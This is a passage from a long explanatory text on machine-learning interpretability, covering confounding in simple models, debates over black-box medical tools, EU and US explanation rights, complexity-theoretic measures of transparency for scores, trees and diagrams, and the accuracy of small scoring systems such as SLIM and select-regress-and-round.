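In both age groups, the risk is 10 percentage points lower for vaccinated people. In the whole population it is 2.5 points higher, because 80% of the older people are vaccinated but only 23% of the younger ones. A linear model that uses only vaccination gives

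risk = 17.5% + 2.5% × vaccinated

while a model that also uses age gives

risk = 15% + 25% × (65 or over) − 10% × vaccinated

Both formulas are correct as predictions. If all we know about someone is that they are vaccinated, they are more likely to be old and therefore more likely to catch flu. The first formula misleads only a reader who takes it to mean that the vaccine raises the risk.

Making the model smaller does not prevent this problem and can cause it. When a solver drops one of two correlated features to meet a size limit, the other's weight also reflects part of the missing feature's effect. A sign rule like the one doctors requested for the sleep apnoea score would forbid a positive weight for vaccination. But if the data did not include age, the best weight the rule allowed would be zero, which would hide the odd result without correcting it.

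Lipton also describes a model by Caruana and colleagues that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would get less of the treatment that had kept them alive. A readable model makes it easier to notice the weight for asthma. But the model doesn't show how hospitals treat asthma, so only a reader who already knows this can tell what is wrong with the weight.

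### Testing a model on its readers

If transparency depends on the reader, researchers need to test it with readers. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain something or present it in understandable terms to a human. They object that many researchers simply declare a type of model interpretable and then optimise it, relying on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it."

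"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" proposes three levels of evidence for interpretability. The most direct is an experiment with real users doing their real task. For the credit score, loan officers could assess actual applications with and without the table, and researchers could count the errors the officers found. A cheaper experiment gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output for an invented client or naming a change that would reverse it. The cheapest level involves no people and measures a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of features.

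Florio and colleagues, and van Dijk, counted question nodes as a proxy for transparency. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such counts mainly when earlier experiments with people have shown that the proxy works. Counts are also hard to compare between different kinds of model. One model may use five features while another compares each case with five typical past cases, and a whole case contains much more information than one feature.

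The best model may also depend on the task. A doctor at the bedside has to understand a result quickly, while a scientist may have days to study a model. An applicant refused a loan wants the reasons for one decision, but someone checking for discrimination needs to know the general pattern. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model if it includes facts they know to be relevant. They offer these ideas as hypotheses to test.

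### Other ways to reach the same goals

The philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether there is a general "black box problem". She argues that "interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning as applied to algorithms. Without an adequate account of interpretability, nobody can determine whether a technical property, such as having few features, captures it. Her objection goes further than Lipton's, because even a precise definition of simulatability would leave open whether simulatability is what people needed.

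She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. Treating interpretability as the goal can lead them to overlook other solutions. For example, an auditor can test for discrimination by comparing a model's decisions and errors across groups, without looking inside the model.

Glenn Rodríguez's case partly supports this argument. A right to have his form rescored would have corrected his parole score, even if COMPAS were a black box. But he would have had to rely on the prison to request the new score and on the company to calculate it honestly. A published scoring table would have made him less dependent on the institutions he was challenging.

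Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of an output from its justification. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with someone who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. A scoring table describes the cause more usefully than that, but it can still leave out the justification. The credit table shows that a client gets 2 points for being a woman, but not whether a lender is entitled to count this against her. Krishnan stops short of making "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

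### Justifying a black box by testing it

Even Doshi-Velez and Kim do not think every system needs an explanation. They give postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples, and argue that an explanation is unnecessary if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if the problem is so well studied and the system so well tested that people trust its decisions. They would still want explanations where the formal statement of a problem leaves out something important, such as an idea of fairness that nobody has fully defined.

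Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that testing can justify the use of black boxes in medicine. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023), which opposes straightforward uses of them, treats his argument as the best objection to its position. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody can yet explain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors used these drugs because they had evidence of their effects. If such evidence is enough for a drug, London sees no reason to reject a well-tested model because nobody can explain how it works.

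He adds that careful tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. A readable model can likewise give a plausible reason for a bad prediction.

London worries mainly that preferring readable models will lead to more deaths if they are less accurate. Suppose that 1,000 of a hospital's patients have a disease. A scoring system detects 850 of them, and a black box detects 900 with no more false alarms. The hospital would miss 50 more cases if it chose the scoring system, so it would need to show that readability has a benefit large enough to make up for them. This argument does not apply when the two models are equally accurate, which is the case for which Rudin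 proposes her strictest rule.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on this dispute and found no consensus or trend towards one. Many authors side either with London or with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wants to make explainability a fifth principle of medical ethics, alongside autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice.

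Blackman and Veerapen partly defend black boxes. They argue that a doctor can examine how developers built and tested a model, much as they would a drug trial, and check whether the training data included patients like their own. They think many critics fail to distinguish between using an unexplained prediction as one piece of evidence and letting it decide the case. They do not extend this defence to black boxes that act without a doctor.

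### Conditions that the tests did not cover

One reply to London is that a model's test results may not apply where people use it. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) considers opacity a problem in medicine partly because it can be harder to ensure that an opaque model works beyond the original data. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen add that results from drug trials carry over to ordinary practice more reliably than those from trials of machine learning models. They describe a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development. When a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting made many of the images ungradable.

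This example shows why a hospital should test a model locally, but a readable model would also have had trouble with dark photographs. Blackman and Veerapen likewise argue that such failures reflect the quality of the model and its training data, and that a sensible-looking explanation does not guarantee that a model will work elsewhere. Readability helps more when local staff know that a feature means something different in their hospital. If a hospital did not give asthma patients extra care, its doctors could see, before anyone was harmed, that the low weight for asthma was unsafe there.

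Another critic in the review rejects the comparison with lithium. A doctor may not know how lithium works, but knows which facts about the patient led them to prescribe it and can reconsider if the patient differs from those in the trials. A doctor using a black box does not know which facts led to the prediction. Blackman and Veerapen suggest comparing the patient with the training data, which helps with differences in recorded features such as age. It helps less with an unusual circumstance that nobody recorded, because the doctor cannot tell whether the prediction depends on something this circumstance would change.

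Accurate predictions may not improve patients' health if doctors ignore them or trust them too much. This is a reason to test the doctor and the model together, which a hospital can do whether the model is a black box or a scoring system.

### When people are owed reasons

Another reply is that people are entitled to more than accuracy. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) accepts that medical knowledge is uncertain but argues, against London, that fair procedures demand explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. A patient takes lithium for their own benefit, so evidence that it usually works gives them a good reason to accept it. A patient who loses a hospital bed to someone else is in a different position, as is a prisoner who is refused parole. Evidence that a tool is accurate on average gives the parole board a reason to use it but does not help the prisoner find out whether his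 own score is wrong.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) argues that disputes over withdrawing treatment that doctors consider futile often arise because doctors have not been open about what they expect to happen, or about whether the real reason is futility or rationing. Black boxes may therefore be poorly suited to such cases, although the paper allows that greater accuracy might make up for this. A readable model would show how it reached a poor prognosis, but the family would still need the hospital to be honest about why it wanted to stop treatment.

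The duty to give reasons may not require a small model. The legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that explanations must meet certain conditions before they can be a moral or legal requirement. Explanations should help people to act and plan, reveal the actual reasons for a decision, and support judgments such as blame. Current methods of explaining AI, they write, often fail to do this. A scoring table reveals the actual reasons for a score, but it may not help people to plan.

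### What European data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

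The company had described something like a very simple scoring system, but apparently not the one behind the decision. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

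The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company must still explain a calculation that is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

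This duty to give an intelligible account still allows companies to use black boxes, but a small model makes it easier to fulfil. For example, one client scores 12 because of two large payment delays and a university education. The lender can tell them that removing any one of these three factors would have prevented the flag. A lender with a black box can look for similar changes by rerunning the model on altered data. But the words "actually applied" suggest that an explanation that only approximates the model could fall short. A scoring table might satisfy the Court if it were short and in plain language, though a label such as "PAY_AMT6" would need translating.

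The right does not force companies to publish their models either. A company that claims the information contains a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

The right covers decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court held in an earlier case that producing a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

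### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets additional rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those for credit scoring and employment screening. Article 13 requires suppliers to provide instructions and to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The design requirement is closer to a rule about the model itself than anything in the GDPR. But it does not prescribe a type of model, so a black box could comply if its users had adequate means of interpreting its output.

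Article 13 does not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed it along with most other requirements for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the problems with the original timetable partly to delays in preparing technical standards.

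Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly and adversely affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain clearly and meaningfully what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also applies when a human makes the final decision with the system's help. The organisation must explain the decision whatever kind of model contributed to it.

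Article 86 was not postponed with other parts of the Act, so it still formally applies from 2 August 2026. However, the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* largely exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the text is read literally, hardly anyone can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027.

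### What US lenders must tell applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to state their principal reasons for refusing credit, in a letter called an adverse-action notice. This duty applies whether the lender uses a scoring table or a black-box model, and the official commentary on the rules does not require any one method of choosing the reasons.

Even with a scoring table, it can be difficult to choose the principal reasons for a decision. In the credit example, a man with all five of the other features scores 16, and the threshold is 10. Removing either large delay would leave him with 11 points, and removing any other feature would leave him with 14, so he would still be flagged. A lender using this table would know exactly how he got 16 points, but would still need a rule for deciding which of the five features were the principal reasons.

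## Transparency as the computational cost of answering questions about a model

A lender that has to give reasons for a refusal could ask a computer a more definite question, such as which is the shortest list of facts that guarantees the flag. Some computer scientists call one class of models more transparent than another if a computer can answer questions like this about it in less time. This definition gives a precise meaning to a word that Lipton and Krishnan found vague, and makes it possible to prove that one class is more transparent than another.

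### Which questions count as easy

The difficulty of answering a question about a model depends on how fast the number of computing steps grows as the model gets larger. A problem is in the class P if some method solves every case of it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. For 60 yes/no features, the square is 3,600, but there are 2⁶⁰ possible clients, or about a billion billion, which is too many to check one by one in practice.

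NP is a class of yes/no problems in which a "yes" is quick to confirm given a solution, although finding the solution may take very long. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, because a fast method for any one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Researchers generally assume that no such method exists, and the results below depend on assumptions of this kind. For a coNP-complete problem, a "no" is quick to confirm with a counterexample. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions. The hardest of these, the #P-complete problems, are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

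Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used these complexity classes to compare free BDDs, linear classifiers and neural networks, all with yes/no features and two possible outputs. A free BDD never tests the same feature twice on one path, so the term covers both ordered BDDs and decision trees. They call one class of models strictly more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is in an easier complexity class for the first than for the second. Their results for four questions are as follows.

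| Question | Free BDDs | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of changed features that flips the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason for the output? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| What is the shortest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many of the possible inputs get a given output? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

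A sufficient reason is a set of a case's feature values that fixes the model's output, whatever values the other features take. The class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem in a single step.

All four questions are easier to answer for diagrams than for neural networks. For linear classifiers, three are easier than for neural networks, but exact counting is not. This agrees with the common opinion that both are more transparent than neural networks, but it does not settle which of the two is better, because finding the shortest sufficient reason is easier for linear classifiers and counting is easier for diagrams.

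### Shortest reasons are easy for scores

In the credit example, a client with all six features has 18 points, 7 more than the 11 required for a flag. A sufficient reason must guarantee the flag even if every feature outside it takes the least helpful value, which in this table is always "no", so it can leave out features worth up to 7 points in total. Leaving out the smallest first removes as many as possible, which here means three of the 2-point features. The two large delays and one smaller feature remain, and they are enough for the flag (5 + 5 + 2 = 12). No two features reach 11 points, so a sufficient reason needs at least three.

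This greedy method also works when some points are negative. Barceló and colleagues rank each fact by how much the total would move towards the other class if that fact changed. In the sleep apnoea score, being a man counts as 6 points in favour of the prediction, because a woman with the same answers would score 6 less. The same ranking gives the smallest set of changes that flips the output. For the client with 18 points, removing the two largest contributions, which are the two large delays, lowers the total to 13 and then 8, so two changes are needed.

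Features in a decision diagram cannot be ranked by a fixed value, because a feature's effect depends on the node. A program can still check quickly whether a proposed reason is sufficient. When a node tests a fact in the reason, the program follows the branch that matches the client, and at every other node it follows both branches. The reason is sufficient if every path the program follows ends in the same class.

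Huang and colleagues use this check to find a reason from which no fact can be dropped. They start with all the client's facts, try removing them one at a time, and put a fact back if its removal would allow a different output. The result depends on the order of removal. For the client with all six features, trying the smaller features first, from the bottom of the table up, leaves the two large delays and the PAY_6 delay. Trying the features from the top down removes the PAY_0 delay first, because the other five still add up to 13 points. The PAY_2 delay must then stay and the PAY_6 delay can go, which leaves four facts worth 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11 points. None of these four can be dropped, but they are not the shortest reason. Finding a shortest reason is NP-complete for diagrams, and Barceló and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees.

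The client with all six features has 12 minimal sufficient reasons, meaning that no feature can be dropped from any of them. Four combine both large delays with one smaller feature, and eight combine one large delay with three smaller features. There are also 14 minimal sets of changes that would remove the flag. Every reason shares at least one feature with every set of changes, since otherwise the changes would leave the reason intact and the flag would stay. Programs use this relationship to list both kinds of explanation together.

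Huang and colleagues studied models trained on 45 public datasets. The largest BDD had 284 nodes, and listing every explanation of both kinds for one case always took less than a tenth of a second. The average number of explanations per case ranged from 2 to 18 across datasets. They acknowledge that it is often unclear which of many explanations people would prefer.

### Counting is easy for diagrams

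To count the flagged clients, a program works backwards through the diagram. At each node, it adds the counts from the two branches to get the number of combinations of the remaining answers that lead to a flag. The counts for the 11-node credit diagram are as follows.

| Level | What a flag still requires | Combinations of remaining answers that lead to a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | this feature | 1 of 2 |
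| 5 | both of the last two; or one of them | 1 of 4; 3 of 4 |
| 4 | all of the last three; two of them; or one of them | 1 of 8; 4 of 8; 7 of 8 |
| 3 | three of the last four; or one of them | 5 of 16; 15 of 16 |
| 2 | 11 points; or 6 points | 5 of 32; 20 of 32 |
| 1 | 11 points | 25 of 64 |

The rule therefore flags 25 of the 64 possible clients, and the program needed only 11 additions to count them. The program can also count with some answers fixed. The rule flags 16 of the 32 combinations with "female" set to yes and 9 of the 32 with "female" set to no. These are shares of possible clients, not of actual ones. They would equal the probability of a flag only if every feature were equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others, but real payment delays tend to occur together.

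Counting is hard for linear classifiers in general because their weights can be any size. The task is then equivalent to counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit, a standard #P-complete problem. Barceló and colleagues show that a fast method can still approximate the count for a linear classifier to any chosen relative accuracy, whereas under standard assumptions no fast method can do this for neural networks.

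### Why small whole numbers matter

Counting becomes easy when the weights are small whole numbers. A program can go through the features one by one, keeping a table of the possible running totals and the number of ways to reach each. With 60 features worth between −5 and 5 points each, there are at most 301 possible totals after any feature, so the count takes about 60 × 301 ≈ 18,000 table entries instead of a check of a billion billion possible clients. Large or finely graded weights can give nearly every client a different total, so the table saves no work.

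The number of running totals also limits the width of the equivalent diagram, since clients with the same total can share a node. For the credit score, the six levels have 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 distinct totals, which add up to 33. The finished diagram needs only 11 nodes because different totals can leave the same rule for the remaining features. As *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) explains, each node on a level of the smallest ordered BDD stands for a different rule.

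Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) state in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* that any linear classifier with n yes/no features and whole-number weights has an equivalent ordered BDD whose size grows at most in proportion to n × W, where W is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights and the threshold. This does not contradict the hardness result, because a ten-digit weight is short to write but can add billions to W. The limit therefore guarantees a small diagram only when the weights are small.

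All four questions are therefore easy to answer for a scoring system with small points. The greedy method finds its shortest reasons, and the table of running totals does the counting. Neither linear classifiers with arbitrary weights nor decision diagrams in general have fast methods for both tasks.

Small points also limit what a score can express. Any linear rule over yes/no features has an equivalent with whole-number weights, and *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) gives the known upper limit on how large they have to be, which grows slightly faster than exponentially with the number of features. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* describes a rule that needs exponentially large weights. The features are numbered, and a case is flagged if the highest-numbered feature present has an odd number. As a rule list, this takes one line per feature, starting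 from the highest number. As a score with a threshold of zero, it needs points at least as large as 1, −1, 2, −3, 5, −8 and so on, because each new feature has to outweigh all the earlier ones that point the other way. The largest is 55 with ten features and 832,040 with thirty. A table with points that large would be impractical on a printed card, but a person could follow the equivalent thirty-node diagram without any arithmetic.

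### Answers on a path that the result does not need

A person's path through a tree or diagram includes every answer on the way to the result, even those that made no difference. The earlier client with two large delays and a degree follows the path yes, yes, no, no, yes. The three yeses guarantee the flag. The two noes mean that this client has no PAY_6 delay and no high payment amount, either of which would have added points. A lender that gave the whole path as its explanation would suggest that the lack of a PAY_6 delay had counted against the client, when it could only have helped.

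All but two of the 26 paths through the credit diagram contain at least one redundant answer. The exceptions are "yes, yes, yes", which ends in a flag, and "no, no", which ends without one. The tree with 25 questions has the same 26 paths, so it has the same redundancy.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that choosing a better tree cannot always avoid paths with redundant answers. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has at least one of ten warning signs. Whatever order the tree tests them in, an applicant who has only the last sign gets nine noes and then a yes, though the yes alone explains the refusal. With m warning signs, this path is m times as long as the reason, even in the smallest possible tree. Izza et al. also show that trees without any redundancy can represent only a very restricted class of rules.

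They then looked for redundancy in existing trees and found it in most of the examples in textbooks and surveys. It was also common in trees that two learning programs built from public data. In published trees that researchers had optimised for both accuracy and sparsity, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. On one path with five features, two were enough. In trees for more complex datasets, the superfluous features on a path sometimes outnumbered the necessary ones by more than seven to one.

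Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable". They worry that a doctor who reads a long path may lose sight of the symptoms that matter. But a redundant path still correctly describes how the model reached its output, and a program can shorten it almost instantly by dropping one fact at a time. Readers without such a program are worse off with a tree than with a score, because they have to trace the other branches to shorten a path by hand, while the client with 18 points only has to see that 7 of them are spare.

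A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose change would alter the output. These explanations are easier to compute in trees. Each path to another class yields at most one, so Huang and colleagues can list them all in polynomial time. In a diagram, the paths can vastly outnumber the nodes, so this method is no longer guaranteed to be fast.

### Narrow diagrams, and votes among small models

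NP-completeness describes the worst case across a whole class of models, so a more detailed analysis looks for the features that make a model hard to explain. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2024) does this for trees, rule lists, ordered BDDs and majority-vote ensembles of these models. For an ordered BDD, the difficulty comes from its width. If the width stays below a fixed limit, a shortest sufficient reason can be found in time polynomial in the size of the diagram, with an exponent that does not depend on the limit. Small point values keep a diagram narrow, so diagrams built from scoring systems are among the easy cases.

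Limiting the length of the reason helps with models of ordinary size, though it does not have the same theoretical effect. With 30 features, there are only 4,525 sets of one, two or three features, and a program can check each set in one pass through the diagram.

Groups of models that vote are much harder to explain than single models. Ordyniak and colleagues show that for a forest of many small trees, each below a fixed size, even finding a reason from which nothing can be dropped is hard. The difficulty comes from combining the trees, so it would remain if a person understood each one. A vote among a few narrow ordered BDDs is easy to explain if they all test the features in the same order. If their orders differ, explaining the vote can be hard even for a fixed number of narrow diagrams.

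Standard complexity classes do not distinguish neural networks of different depths, so Barceló and colleagues also compared them on a finer scale. They proved that finding the smallest change is strictly easier with 6 layers than with 36, for networks whose weights have few digits and under a further assumption about the scale.

### Other questions about a model

The ranking of the three classes depends on which questions researchers choose, as Barceló and colleagues point out, so later work has tried other questions. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) looks for the largest number of features that can change without changing the output. The client with all six credit features would still be flagged if they were a man with no degree and no high payment amount, but any four changes would remove the flag. This question is in P for free BDDs and linear classifiers and harder for neural networks, as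 with the smallest-change question.

The survey *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) finds that semifactual, or "even-if", explanations are hard to compute for almost all models except linear models and decision trees. For trees, the largest possible change is easy to compute, but a shortest sufficient reason, which many studies treat as an even-if explanation, is not.

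A sufficient reason can also be allowed to hold in most cases instead of all. In the credit example, the two large delays lead to a flag for 15 of the 16 combinations of the other answers, so they would be a sufficient reason at a level of 90%. Such a reason is shorter but can be harder to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that, for rules built from a list of either-or conditions, finding one is at least as hard as any problem in a class that combines the difficulties of searching and counting. It also argues that sufficient and contrastive reasons suit people better than the importance scores of methods such as SHAP, because they show directly what is enough for a result or what would have to change.

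All these questions concern one client, but an auditor also wants to know what holds for everyone. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) studies conditions that every member of a class meets. In the credit example, one such condition is that every flagged client has at least one of the two large delays. The paper determines how hard it is to find such conditions for different families of classifiers but gives no algorithms for finding them.

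### What computing time leaves out

Most of these results assume yes/no features that can vary independently, but real scoring tables often break this assumption. In the sleep apnoea score, a woman under 60 with hypertension and a body mass index of 42 scores 4 + 2 + 2 − 6 = 2, which exceeds the threshold of 1. A program that treats the lines of the table as unrelated will give hypertension, an index of at least 30 and an index of at least 40 as the reason. It includes the second fact because it allows for an index that is at least 40 but below 30, which is impossible. Hypertension and an index of at least 40 are enough. Huang and colleagues warn that a program must know which yes/no features come from the same measurement, and their own method accepts features with more than two values. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) also extends the analysis of linear models to several kinds of input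 and to a broad class of models that add up one contribution per feature.

The hardness results also matter little for small models. With 20 yes/no features there are about a million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all and answer any of these questions exactly, even for a neural network. Hard problems can be manageable in larger models too. Huang and colleagues cite work in which programs quickly explained random forests, even though explaining random forests is NP-hard.

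Shi and colleagues converted neural networks with yes/no inputs into circuits that a computer can query efficiently. They turned each unit of the network into a diagram by tracking its running totals, which let them handle units with hundreds of inputs, where the older method of Chan and Darwiche had managed dozens. In a test with handwritten digits, they found two very accurate networks that differed greatly in how many pixels had to change before the output flipped. The conversion made it possible to answer questions about the networks exactly, but it did not produce anything a person could read.

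The main objection to using computing time as a measure of transparency is that a model can be easy for a computer to analyze but too large for a person to understand. A decision tree with a million nodes belongs to the same class as one with ten, and most of the questions in the table remain easy to answer for it, but nobody could understand the whole tree. Similarly, a regression with 100 features and weights of up to 10, given to three decimal places, becomes a whole-number score when its weights are multiplied by 1,000. The running total after each feature can then take at most about a million values. A computer can count the score's outputs in seconds, so by this standard it is nearly as transparent as the six-line credit score, although no clerk could work with it.

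Barceló and colleagues accept that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and they do not claim that theirs is definitive. Their measure shows whether exact answers can be found with a reasonable amount of computation, which matters to a lender that must explain a decision correctly. An answer's usefulness also depends partly on its length. If a linear classifier gives one point for each of 500 features and flags anyone with at least 200, a computer can immediately find a shortest sufficient reason for flagging someone, but that reason contains 200 facts.

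## Whether small models lose accuracy

A court or hospital that chooses a small model for its transparency may have to accept more errors. On many tables of records about people, the best small models come within one or two percentage points of the accuracy of the best large ones. On other data the gap is five points or more, and a short scoring system cannot work on raw images.

### Why the exact weights matter little

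In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes collected evidence that linear models can predict well without carefully fitted weights. Models that gave every feature the same weight, with only the sign chosen in advance, beat expert judges at tasks such as predicting students' grades. These equal-weight models often did nearly as well as models with fitted weights.

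Equal weights can predict almost as well as the best weights. Suppose the best weights for three features, measured on a common scale, are 3, 2 and 1. The sum with these weights has a correlation with an equally weighted sum of 0.93 if the features are unrelated, and 0.98 if each pair of features has a correlation of 0.5. In the second case, if the best sum has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, the equally weighted sum has a correlation of 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49. Equal weights do worse when one feature matters far more than the rest. With best weights of 10, 1 and 1 and unrelated features, the correlation between the two sums is only 0.69.

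Ustun and Rudin also tested equal weights on the six datasets they used for RiskSLIM. With at most five features, equal weights nearly matched RiskSLIM's AUC on the re-arrest data (0.698 against 0.699) and the mammograms (0.842 against 0.843). They did worse on the bank data (0.715 against 0.760) and on spam (0.861 against 0.928). The risks predicted with equal weights were much less reliable than the rankings. On the re-arrest data, their calibration error was 21.8%, against 2.4% for RiskSLIM. CHADS2 avoids much of this problem because its makers took the risk for each total from observed stroke rates instead of calculating it from the points.

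### Simple rules for bail and 22 other tasks

In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a method that needs no special software. Their method, select-regress-and-round, picks a few features by stepwise regression and fits a logistic regression to them. It then rescales the coefficients so that the largest equals a chosen whole number, and rounds them all.

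Jung and colleagues' main example is bail. When an American judge sets bail, defendants who cannot pay wait for trial in jail. Jung and colleagues used 165,000 cases of non-violent offences from a large city to build a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. For this score, they chose the two features themselves.

| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
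| 18 to 20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26 to 30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31 to 50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

A score based on two features, a defendant's age and number of missed court dates, performed almost identically to a random forest with 64 features at every release rate. One possible rule releases everyone who scores below 10.5 without bail. A 35-year-old who has missed two court dates scores 10 and would be released, while a 22-year-old who has missed one scores 12 and would need bail. The judges had released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants missed a court date. The rule would release 84%, and an estimated 13.6% would miss one.

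These figures are partly estimates, because nobody knows what a defendant would have done if the judge had decided differently. Jung and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes with a regression model. When they assumed that judges had acted on an unrecorded fact that doubled or halved the odds of a missed court date, the estimates typically moved by only half a percentage point. But the regression may understate the random forest's advantage, because the estimated outcomes don't reflect patterns that the forest finds and the regression misses.

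The researchers then applied the full recipe to 22 public datasets in which every case's outcome is known. They left out tasks such as image recognition, which people could not plausibly do from the recorded features. Scores with at most five features and points from −3 to 3 had an average AUC of 87%, about the same as logistic regression with all the features (38 on average). Random forests averaged 92%. SLIM, given up to six hours per model, matched the recipe's average accuracy of 86%.

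Jung and colleagues also prove a formula for how much a simplification costs. They treat the simple score as the full model's score plus random noise, and write γ for the variance of this noise divided by the variance of the full model's scores within each class. If both the scores and the noise follow bell curves, then

AUC of the simple score = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the full model's AUC is 0.90, it drops to 0.89 when γ is 0.1, to 0.85 when γ is 0.5 and to 0.82 when γ is 1. A ranking can thus survive a fair amount of rough rounding. The formula says nothing about patterns that the full model has missed as well, and Jung and colleagues suggest a logistic regression as the full model. It therefore helps to explain why short scores keep up with regressions, but not why random forests did five points better.

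### Predicting who will be arrested again

Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, compared SLIM with eight other methods on records of 33,796 prisoners whom 15 American states released in 1994. The methods predicted six kinds of arrest within three years from 48 yes/no features, of which SLIM could use at most eight, with points from −10 to 10. They kept a third of the prisoners for testing, and the methods had the following AUCs on that third.

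| Arrest for | Share arrested | SLIM | Random forest | Best of the eight other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Drugs | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Fatal violence | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

On five of the six tasks, SLIM came within 0.02 of the best method. On fatal violence, boosted trees (a long series of small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) did much better than SLIM. Only about 80 people in the test set were arrested for this, so chance could explain part of the gap. The random forest did no better than guessing on this task, so complexity alone did not help.

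The study's design may have slightly favoured SLIM. Yes/no features suit scoring systems, and when Zeng and colleagues used exact ages and counts instead, one black-box model improved by 7.7% at predicting fatal violence, though most methods changed little. The records also contained nothing on employment or family and very little on education. Complex models predicted little better than SLIM from these 48 features, but their advantage might have been larger with more detailed records.

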